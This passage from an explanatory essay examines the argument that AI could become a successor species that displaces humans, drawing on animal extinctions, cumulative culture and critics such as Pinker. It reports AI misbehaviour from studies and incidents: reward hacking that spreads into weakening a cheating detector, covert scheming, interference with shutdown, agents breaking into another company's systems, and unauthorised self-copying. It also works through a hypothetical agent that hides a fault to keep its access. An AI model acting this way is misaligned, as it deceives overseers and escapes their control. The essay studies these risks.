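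The decline of Grauer's gorilla followed the same pattern. Many of the people who killed the gorillas lived around remote mines and hunted for meat because they had no butcher nearby. Some of the mines produced coltan, an ore used in electronics, and the people who bought phones made with it did not know about the killings.

People have sometimes set out to exterminate a species. Between 1888 and 1909, the Tasmanian government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial predators also known as Tasmanian tigers. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Even in this case, farmers were trying to protect their sheep, and they would probably have left thylacines alone if they had believed the animals ate only wallabies.

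The harm humans do to animals through indifference is the part of the record that best supports Russell. In Scientific American, he argues that the danger comes from highly capable machines that are misaligned, not from machines that spontaneously turn evil, as in Hollywood films. An AI that needed land for solar panels and data centres could be as indifferent to the farmers living there as a coltan buyer is to gorillas.

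Humans threaten many species by eating them or using their bodies, and others by competing with them for resources. Only the second threat carries over to AI, which would have no such use for people. An AI would compete with people only for things that both needed, such as land, energy, water and metals. It might take these things, trade for them or look elsewhere, and it wouldn't necessarily make the same choice as humans have.

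### Can the comparison give a probability?

The history of humans and animals is good evidence that one kind of being can gain control over the fate of many others, and that this requires no malice. It doesn't show how likely AI is to do the same to humans.

Any estimate of humanity's odds under AI based on what happened to other animals depends on which animals are counted. Among mammals over 44 kilograms, about half of species have died out in the last 50,000 years. Among all mammals, roughly 80 of 6,500 species, or a little over 1%, have died out since 1500. All these cases also involve the same dominant species, humans, so they are closer to a single observation than to thousands.

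A probability has to come from the separate steps of the argument. Carlsmith divided his own version into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| People can affordably build powerful AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
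| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls such figures subjective and highly unstable. Raising both of the 40% estimates to 80%, for example, would bring the total to about 21%. The comparison with chimpanzees and gorillas might make the fifth claim more believable, but it has almost no bearing on whether safe AI is hard to build.

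Not knowing the probability is a poor reason to ignore the argument. Ngo borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they would still prepare. Ngo also warns against applying this reasoning to very small probabilities. He thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were really much less than 1%, something would probably be wrong with the basic concepts, and researchers should fix that first. Carlsmith adds that with AI, "we get to build the aliens in question". People could build them differently, or not build them at all.

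### How often do people make the argument?

People who worry about AI seem to rely on the idea of a successor species less often than its fame suggests. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in 2025) collected the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning into premises and conclusions, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the resulting chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

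The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic. Seven of the 115 pessimistic chains of reasoning in the catalogue (about 6%), from six speakers, contained the argument that AI will make humans obsolete and become their successor species. The study's summary of this argument, which doesn't mention animals, is that AI takes over because humans no longer contribute anything unique and have become a bottleneck.

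An argument closer to Ngo's was twice as common, appearing in 14 chains from 12 speakers. In it, a misaligned superintelligence pursues its own goals, seeks resources and pushes humanity aside. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts or the public, and an argument's popularity is not evidence that it is sound.

Koçak and colleagues also looked at where optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, statements of fact made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, meaning those that did not follow from another disagreement. Causal claims made up 29% of the premises and 40% of the root disagreements. The dispute over the second species argument seems to follow the same pattern. Hardly anyone denies that the fate of gorillas depends on humans, but people disagree about what caused this.

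## Was it intelligence that gave humans power over other animals?

The second species argument assumes that humans control other animals because humans are cleverer. If human power came mainly from something else, a cleverer AI would not necessarily gain the same power over humans.

### Clever animals without power

Intelligence doesn't seem to give other animals much control over one another. Elephants have brains more than three times as heavy as ours, but they don't control moths, and chimpanzees don't control mice. Chimpanzees can harm weaker species, as they did at Ngogo in Uganda, where they hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the monkeys became scarce. But leopards kill monkeys too, and neither predator decides where monkeys live or which of them breed.

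Animals with very different brains can also score similarly on intelligence tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes this claim for ravens. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave 18 macaques and baboons tests designed for apes and small children, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes. None of these animals has more than local power over other species.

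Humans are the only species with anything like control over the planet, so any theory about where such control comes from rests on a single case. Humans have bigger brains than chimpanzees, but they also have language, fire, nimbler hands, longer childhoods and a habit of cooperating with strangers, and we can't tell from one case which of these differences mattered. AI Impacts also notes that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term, since a calculator is better at sums than any human but has no power over anyone.

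If intelligence brings power only above some threshold, elephants and chimpanzees could be below it and humans above it, much as an animal with half the lift it needs cannot fly. The evidence from animals would then neither refute the argument nor support it much.

Human history is a better test, because human brains have stayed roughly the same size while human power has grown enormously. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains like ours were one kind of large mammal among many. Klotz (2026) notes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the population was perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago and is more than eight billion today. A better brain can't explain this later growth in human power.

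### Cumulative culture

Many anthropologists and psychologists think humans gained this power through cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, which turns forwards but doesn't slip back. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how many people with fairly weak individual intelligence, working over many generations, can produce things that no single genius could invent. Even paper clips and dinner forks were developed through a series of worse versions.

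The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary peoples in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). A Genius has a one in ten chance of working out a certain invention alone during a lifetime, while a Butterfly has a chance of only one in a thousand. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, and each Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend knows the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. The share of people who end up with the invention, p, is then:

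p = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − sp)^f]

Here a is the chance of inventing it alone, f is the number of friends, and s is the chance of learning it from a friend who has it. The term in square brackets is the chance of learning it from at least one friend. This gives a p of 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies, who are a hundred times less inventive.

Ideas in this model spread like infections. Each Genius who has the invention passes it on to half a person on average, so it keeps dying out, while each Butterfly passes it on to five. When this average, s × f, is above 1, even a very rare invention can reach nearly everyone. This makes the idea of a threshold more exact, but the threshold is for learning from others rather than inventing alone.

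Intelligence still matters in Henrich's model. If nobody invented anything, there would be nothing to spread, and a people as inventive as the Geniuses and as sociable as the Butterflies would do better than either.

Culture can also preserve knowledge that nobody fully understands. Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. Amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped these steps because the food tasted fine without them would slowly poison her family. She could avoid this by copying her mother exactly, even without knowing why the steps mattered.

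### Toddlers and apes

If culture is the main difference between humans and other apes, humans should be especially good at learning from others even before they have had much schooling. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia, and were used to people.

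Each participant worked through 16 kinds of task, which took three to five hours in total. Ten were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward after someone moved it or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. If human cognition were simply better all round, the children should have been ahead on both kinds. Some of the results were:

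| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing towards a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

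The children matched the chimpanzees on physical problems and got about twice as many of the social ones right. Much of their social lead came from learning by watching, and without that part of the test the lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

Other primatologists doubted that the comparison was fair. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, pointed out that the children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and watched a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, confined and watching a human. These differences would matter most on social tasks. They added that apes do learn from other apes, and that wild chimpanzee groups have their own traditions.

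Herrmann and colleagues replied that the children had been shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. They also cited a survey by Boesch, one of their critics, which concluded that using human experimenters didn't seem to explain why humans do better. They agreed that apes are skilled social learners, but thought that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children copy the exact method. If so, a score of 10% reflects habit as much as inability. Exact copying is still important, because a cook needs to do it to make manioc safe.

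The tie on physical tasks is less striking than it looks, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared apes with children between the ages of two and four. The two groups did about equally well on physical tasks at two, but by four the children had improved while the apes had stayed at the same level. The children may have improved because they were learning from adults, as Tomasello and Henrich would expect, or because human brains develop further. The study can't separate these explanations, since every child in it grew up among people.

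Herrmann and colleagues also considered another reading of their results. The children did better than the apes on three physical tasks that involved working out causes, so humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. On either reading, a mental ability sets humans apart. Exposure to culture is not enough without it, since a chimpanzee raised among books would still not learn to read. The cultural explanation therefore challenges the idea that individual problem-solving gave humans their power, but is compatible with the broader idea that human minds did.

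### Well-equipped explorers

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from nineteenth-century explorers who were stranded in places where other people had lived for thousands of years. According to OpenEvo's *Lost explorers*, European and American explorers died in Australia and the Arctic because they lacked the knowledge that local hunter-gatherers had built up.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic with 129 men, two reinforced ships and about three years' food. All of them died. In *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, Bayne compares them with a smaller party that John and James Ross had led to a nearby region more than a decade earlier. The Rosses made friends with an Inuit community, who taught them about clothing, diet, shelter and transport. They survived four Arctic winters and came home.

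Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 on their way back from crossing Australia. They were tough, experienced and lavishly equipped, but they collapsed beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers ate nardoo, a wild fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably didn't know how to remove a substance in it that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

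These cases are persuasive about survival because the explorers were presumably as intelligent as the locals and had more equipment. The comparison between Ross and Franklin is less clear-cut, since Franklin's expedition was several times larger and the land might not have fed so many people however well they hunted. Henrich also chose his stories to make a point. But the general pattern is hard to dispute, because very few people today could survive an Arctic winter without other people's inventions.

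The same cases suggest that accumulated knowledge doesn't always give people power over others. The Inuit knew far more than Franklin did about living in the Arctic, but Britain and later Canada came to rule them. People can accumulate knowledge of how to live well in one place without accumulating the know-how, ships, numbers and institutions to take over other places.

### Why culture might make AI more dangerous

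If humans owe their power to sharing what they learn, AI has some obvious advantages. A child takes about twenty years to absorb a small part of what humanity knows. An AI learns from a large share of everything people have written. A company can then copy it as easily as any other file, and each copy starts with everything the original knew. Ngo counts copying and cultural learning among the ways human-level AI could become superintelligent.

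Copies of an AI can share what they learn after being copied in two ways. Engineers can collect the experience of many copies and train the next version on it, so every new copy benefits. The copies can also leave notes and code for one another, much as people do. In Henrich's model, each copy would have a chance close to 1 of learning from a friend, and could have thousands of friends. AIs no more inventive than ordinary people might then improve their knowledge much faster than people do.

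But written knowledge leaves things out. Franklin's ships carried more than a thousand books, but these did not save his crews. Surgeons, welders and chip-factory technicians have skills that they learned by practice and could not fully write down. An AI would have to learn these skills by watching people or by trial and error, and the equipment would limit how fast its copies could do so.

Humans could also learn from an AI culture. Gorillas could not read human plans or borrow human tools, but people can read an AI's notes and run its code. This advantage would fade if AIs hid their notes or developed ideas too complicated for people to follow.

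### One modern person in the Stone Age

Ngo argues that a single modern person sent back to the Stone Age would not take over the world, which limits both the argument from intelligence and the argument from culture. An engineer would know that iron comes from ore, but she would have to find the ore, make charcoal and build a furnace while feeding herself among people whose language she didn't speak. Even a whole lifetime might not be long enough to make one good axe, and she could die early from an infected cut.

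Stone Age people had brains much like hers, so her advantage would be knowledge rather than intelligence. The example suggests that even thousands of years of inherited knowledge are of little use to one person alone. People also need others to work with, tools to start from, and time.

AI would be better placed than the engineer in two of these respects. It would arrive in a world that already had power stations, laboratories and a global network for sending instructions and money. It could also exist in large numbers. A company that ran 100,000 copies for a month would get more than 8,000 years of work, although many copies might repeat each other's efforts.

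Small groups have also taken over large societies by using what they found there. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. He succeeded because smallpox and a civil war had weakened the empire and tens of thousands of local people fought on his side. An AI might likewise pay or persuade people to help it, so it would not need a robot for every job.

Delays are harder to overcome, because copies of an AI can think in parallel but a factory still takes years to build and a crop trial lasts a season. People would have that long to notice what was happening. Ngo's example is therefore a good reason to doubt that one brilliant AI would take over within days of being switched on, but a weak reason to doubt that millions of AIs could do so over decades, while people were giving them more and more of the world's work.

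### Do AI agents build on each other's work?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, can already accumulate knowledge when a computer can check the results.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a small example of something close to cumulative culture in AI. Researchers gave an AI coding agent its own code and let it write modified versions of itself. They kept the working versions in an archive, and each new version started from one of these. The share of problems solved on a standard test of software repair rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model never changed, so the improvement came from better tools and methods that later versions inherited. The system did worse when the researchers let it build only on the latest version. The process differed from cumulative culture in that people supplied the test for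 deciding which versions to keep.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 copies of Claude a larger task: writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the copies relied on notes, shared files and a record of who was working on what. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

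The copies worked well together while there were many separate faults to fix. When they reached Linux, which was one huge task, they all hit the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so Carlini had to find a way to divide the work. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a study from Google and MIT, found a similar pattern across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, which agents could split into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Communicating took effort that the agents could have put into the problem, and they passed on one another's mistakes.

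Copies may also be too alike to offer each other many new ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers from more than 70 language models to open-ended requests and found that even models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers. When researchers asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, most answers described a river or a weaver. Culture improves by keeping the best of many different attempts, so a million copies with the same idea may be little better than one.

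So the reply that culture makes AI more formidable is already partly right. AI agents inherit an enormous amount of knowledge and share it almost perfectly, but they have mostly needed people to divide up the work and decide what counts as an improvement. These limits may not last, since companies have already replaced all the models used in these experiments with better ones. It would be more worrying if a large group of agents kept making progress for months on problems with no automatic test.

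### Is intelligence good for survival?

Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a good long-term strategy for survival. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria have nothing like general intelligence, yet horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. He also cites research which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

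Mass extinctions are his main test. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they spread into habitats the dinosaurs had occupied. Palaeontologists do not cite intelligence among the traits that explain which species survived.

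Klotz then argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took roughly 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks any general intelligence powerful enough to change its surroundings can do so in ways it can't predict, so even a well-aligned AI might have the same problem.

Some of these comparisons favour his conclusion. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are whole groups of species, while *Homo sapiens* is one. It would be fairer to compare them with the primates, which have lasted more than 50 million years. Intelligence may also not be the only trait that endangers its owners. Cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, and some geologists think this set off an ice age that nearly wiped them out. Klotz acknowledges other weaknesses, including that we see only the lineages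 that happened to survive. He also grants that no species in earlier mass extinctions was clever enough to deflect an asteroid, and that people might learn through culture to manage the risks they create.

Even if Klotz is right, his argument is about how long a successor species would last, not whether it could take power. He accepts that humans dominate the planet and that their intelligence gives them extraordinary power. A species can do terrible damage to others in a tiny fraction of the time it takes to find out whether it will last. Horseshoe crabs survived the asteroid, but people now collect them for food, for bait and for their blood, which drug companies use to test for contamination. One of the four living species is endangered.

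## Does it matter that humans design AI?

People choose what an AI learns from, what it may do and whether to release it, and they can withdraw a version they don't like. Gorillas had no such control over how humans evolved. Critics of the second species argument conclude that the makers of AI can keep control of it. Some add that an AI would not want to take control, because it never had to compete for food or mates.

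### What makers can control

Carlsmith raises the design objection himself and considers how makers might control an AI's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to schedule operations. The makers can train it to put urgent patients first. They can leave out abilities it doesn't need, such as writing software, and connect it to the operating-theatre calendar but not to the payroll.

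An AI therefore doesn't need perfect objectives to be safe. Carlsmith calls an AI fully aligned if no physically possible input would make it act on an objective its designers didn't intend, and practically aligned if none of the inputs it will actually receive would. If the scheduling AI would misuse the payroll but is never connected to it, the fault does no harm. An AI's makers can withhold that kind of access, whereas gorillas could not keep early humans away from spears and fire. Carlsmith still thinks an AI that would seize power in some possible situation is a warning sign, because its makers then have to make sure that situation never arises.

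Developers can also test and correct an AI in ways no employer can with a new employee. Before releasing it, they can put it through thousands of invented situations, wipe its memory after each one and retrain it if it behaves badly.

### What training leaves open

Training shapes an AI's behaviour without fully determining its goals. In reinforcement learning, people or software score a model's attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the model. If two different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, they would earn the same score, and the developers might not discover which one the model had learned until the situation changed.

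Carlsmith gives two small examples of AIs earning rewards without doing what their designers wanted. Researchers rewarded an AI in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it drove in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Human raters rewarded another AI for grasping an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp it. Such faults would be hard to fix if an AI's work was too complicated for the raters to follow, since a high score might then mean only that the work looked good.

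*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more worrying case, in which researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, getting credit without solving the problem. The model then began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the program about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. The researchers found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly didn't spread to other situations.

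Competition could weaken developers' control over an AI even if they knew how to train it properly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a company whose AI produces successful advertisements for a year under close supervision. The managers have not had to correct anything for months, so they stop checking its work to save money. Later they give the AI a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire people. A rival that kept checking everything would be slower and lose business.

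Hendrycks presents this as fiction, and competition doesn't always have this effect. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but they rarely save money by skipping safety inspections, because regulators can ground their planes. Competing AI companies could also keep strong controls if they all had to meet the same standard. Most countries don't yet inspect AI companies the way they inspect airlines.

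### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the comparison with gorillas confuses intelligence with dominance. In a debate with Russell, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he said that humans have both because we evolved by natural selection, and our ancestors had to compete for scarce resources and mates. An engineer who designs a machine to pursue some other goal has no reason to include a desire to dominate. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from one of his books published by Popular Science, Pinker mocks the idea of intelligence as "an all-powerful, wish-granting potion".

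The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case in their 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. *Instrumental succession* (2026) similarly warns that people expect AI to behave like an animal, although animals get their goals from evolution and AI is a product of engineering.

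This is a good objection to anyone who infers from apes that AI will crave status or territory. It is less reassuring about today's AI than it was in 2019, because companies now train their models on an enormous amount of human writing, including millions of stories about ambition, revenge and survival. Zador and LeCun's argument also does not justify their prediction that robots would remain under human command. An AI with no wish to dominate people could still disobey them if that helped it to do something else.

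### From a task to a grab for control

That possibility is the basis of the argument from instrumental goals, which are things an agent seeks because they help with many other aims. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move all its customer records to a new system by Friday. On Tuesday the agent discovers a fault in its own earlier work. The argument would then run as follows:

1. The agent's aim is to have all the records in the new system by Friday.
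2. It makes plans by predicting what would happen if it took different actions.
3. It understands its situation well enough to predict that an administrator who heard about the fault might cut off its access.
4. Without access, it could not finish, so plans in which it keeps its access do better by the standard of its aim.
5. Unless something else counts against those plans, it chooses one of them and hides the fault.

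The agent needs no fear of death or love of power for this to happen. If it expects a 95% chance of finishing when it hides the fault and 80% when it reports it, hiding is better for an agent that values only finishing. Suppose that finishing is worth 1 and that training has also given the agent an aversion to deception, worth *c*. It will then hide the fault only if

0.95 − c > 0.80

so any aversion stronger than 0.15 keeps it honest. If reporting the fault would cut its chance of finishing to 10%, the aversion would have to be stronger than 0.85. An agent that behaves well when little depends on it may therefore behave differently when control would help a great deal.

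The same reasoning could apply to money, computing power or influence over people, since these all help with many different aims. Carlsmith's example comes from an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders also learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith acknowledges that the world was very simple and that nobody had tried to discourage the behaviour.

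Critics dispute several of the argument's assumptions. Pinker pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The phone is a weak counterexample because it makes no plans. The bee is a better one because it shows that an agent's goals can require it to sacrifice itself. But the argument predicts self-preservation only where survival helps achieve the goal. An agent with a bee's priorities might let someone delete it once the records had been moved, but still protect its access until then.

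Pinker also doubted that anybody would build a powerful AI with a single goal. He said that engineers give a car brakes and a steering wheel as well as an engine, and that a machine that pursued one aim regardless of side effects would be stupid, not superintelligent. Russell replied that several goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures. If that ranking leaves out something people care about, a very capable AI might sacrifice it in a way no one foresaw. Russell is right, but the omission wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic. That would depend on how large the gap was and whether the AI asked when it was unsure.

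Carlsmith himself thinks the assumptions about planning may be misleading. He describes an AI that runs a power grid and wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns during storms. It is misaligned, but it might never consider plans for getting more computing power or stopping people from removing it, because training had steered it away from such ideas. People are similar in some ways, since the idea of murdering someone to get promoted doesn't occur to most of us. Carlsmith doubts it would be easy to keep an AI from considering such plans if it fully understood how useful power would be.

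It also matters how far ahead an agent's aims extend. An agent that cares only about Friday's deadline has little to gain from controlling a power station next year. Anyone who predicts that AI would try to take over the world must assume that it wants something large or lasting, which is why Ngo included large-scale goals in his version of the second species argument. Those who agree with Pinker can add that most people are not very power-hungry. Carlsmith replies that this is partly because power is hard to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, even though few try to build a billion-dollar company.

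### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents could escape their makers' control in the real world. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

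OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in the same month, covered the company's response. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. This is a problem for the design objection, because makers can't correct an AI's behaviour until they notice it.

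METR thought that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was being scored. If so, they were pursuing a narrow task rather than trying to gain lasting power over Hugging Face or anyone else, which supports Pinker and LeCun's view that AI needn't have a general wish to dominate. But the incident also closely fits the argument from instrumental goals, in which an agent with a limited task takes things it has no right to because they would help, and this is bad for the owners even if the agent has no wish to dominate them.

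In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Testing caught the fault before the public could use the model, a kind of control that gorillas never had over humans. But one of the world's richest AI companies had not managed to train its best model to keep to its instructions.

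Experiments on whether models resist being turned off are also hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that they would soon be shut down. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown, but far less often when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the interference disappeared in their tests when the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems. This suggests that the models were confused about their priorities rather than attached to their own existence. Palisade later reported that some models occasionally interfered even when the instructions forbade it.

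In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the Belgian philosopher Boudry argues that much of the bad behaviour in tests has another innocent explanation: models continue the kind of story they are given. If researchers write a scenario about a rogue AI, the model produces what a rogue AI would do, just as it would declare its love in a romance. This may well explain some results from artificial tests. It is less helpful when agents have access to real systems, because the break-in is real even if the model is only acting out a story.

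There is also evidence that developers can correct such failures. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on bad advice until the models misbehaved in many unrelated ways. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored their good behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to consider a set of rules against secret misconduct before acting. The share of tests in which it secretly broke the rules fell from 13% to 0.4%.

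A rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 cases if agents faced a similar temptation a million times. A larger weakness is that o3 recognised more often after the training that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made it behave better. So they couldn't be sure how much of the improvement would last outside the laboratory.

Most of the time, models do roughly what people ask, and their developers rate the danger as low. In a pilot report on sabotage published in October 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model its best aligned so far but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compared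 the model to an experienced mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places.

These ratings come from companies judging their own products and apply to particular models under particular safeguards. They are good evidence that people who worked with an AI in 2025 were in little danger of losing control of the world to it, but weak evidence about superintelligence, because an AI that can't defeat its makers' safeguards today has little to gain by trying.

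### Could competition breed selfish AI?

Hendrycks thinks AI could come to behave like an evolved animal even if no engineer wanted it to. Natural selection needs only the three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI meets all three because companies offer different models, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

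Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at other people's expense, whatever its intentions. Suppose some firms tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they may earn more and attract imitators. A simple model shows how quickly they could spread:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × [(1 + a)(1 − r)]ⁿ

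The odds are the number of rule-breaking agents divided by the number of honest ones. In each round of copying, *a* is the rule-breakers' advantage and *r* is the share of rule-breakers that inspectors find and remove. If 10% of agents break the rules at the start, the odds are 1 to 9. With an advantage of 10% and no inspections, rule-breakers become the majority after 24 rounds. If inspectors remove 5% of them each round, it takes about 50 rounds. If inspectors remove 10%, rule-breaking slowly declines. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that people can keep rule-breakers in the minority without catching every one, as long as they remove them at least as fast as the market spreads them.

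Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because people with foresight decide which AIs to keep. Breeders can select for tameness, and Boudry gives the example of dogs in a popular version of the argument, Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. Most dogs are friendly, he argues, because for thousands of years people have killed the ones that attacked them, or not let them breed. Customers likewise want helpful AI, and companies hurry to retrain a chatbot that threatens or insults people. Boudry accepts that some people breed dogs to fight, and that criminals may do the same with AI, but he thinks the danger then comes from the breeder's intentions.

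The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with pets less comforting. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs compete without human control. They think that even breeding is risky. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, whereas AI companies select for intelligence, which people rely on to stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs have become vastly stronger over decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only considers positions on the board. It can't make plans about its owner or its power supply, so its obedience is weak evidence about an agent that can.

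Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a better point in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) when they argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and that such tests could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry's essay for Human Progress quotes a line from Darwin on breeding that supports this argument: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder could mistake a dog for tame if it bit only when nobody was watching. Researchers are learning to examine what happens inside AI models, which might let them select for more than good behaviour, but they can't yet reliably identify a model's goals.

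Digital organisms can evolve to exploit one another when people don't choose which ones reproduce. In Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites that no one had designed evolved to exploit other programs, and then parasites of those parasites evolved. Boudry agrees that AI which reproduced like this outside human control would be dangerous, and says that people should probably ban it. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how close such AI is, noting that people chose the tests even in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

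Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions, and in other experiments have made unauthorised copies by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve, but think it could start the kind of evolution they fear. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, Müller and colleagues want "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI. This would be difficult now, because companies have published many models that anybody can download, alter and copy.

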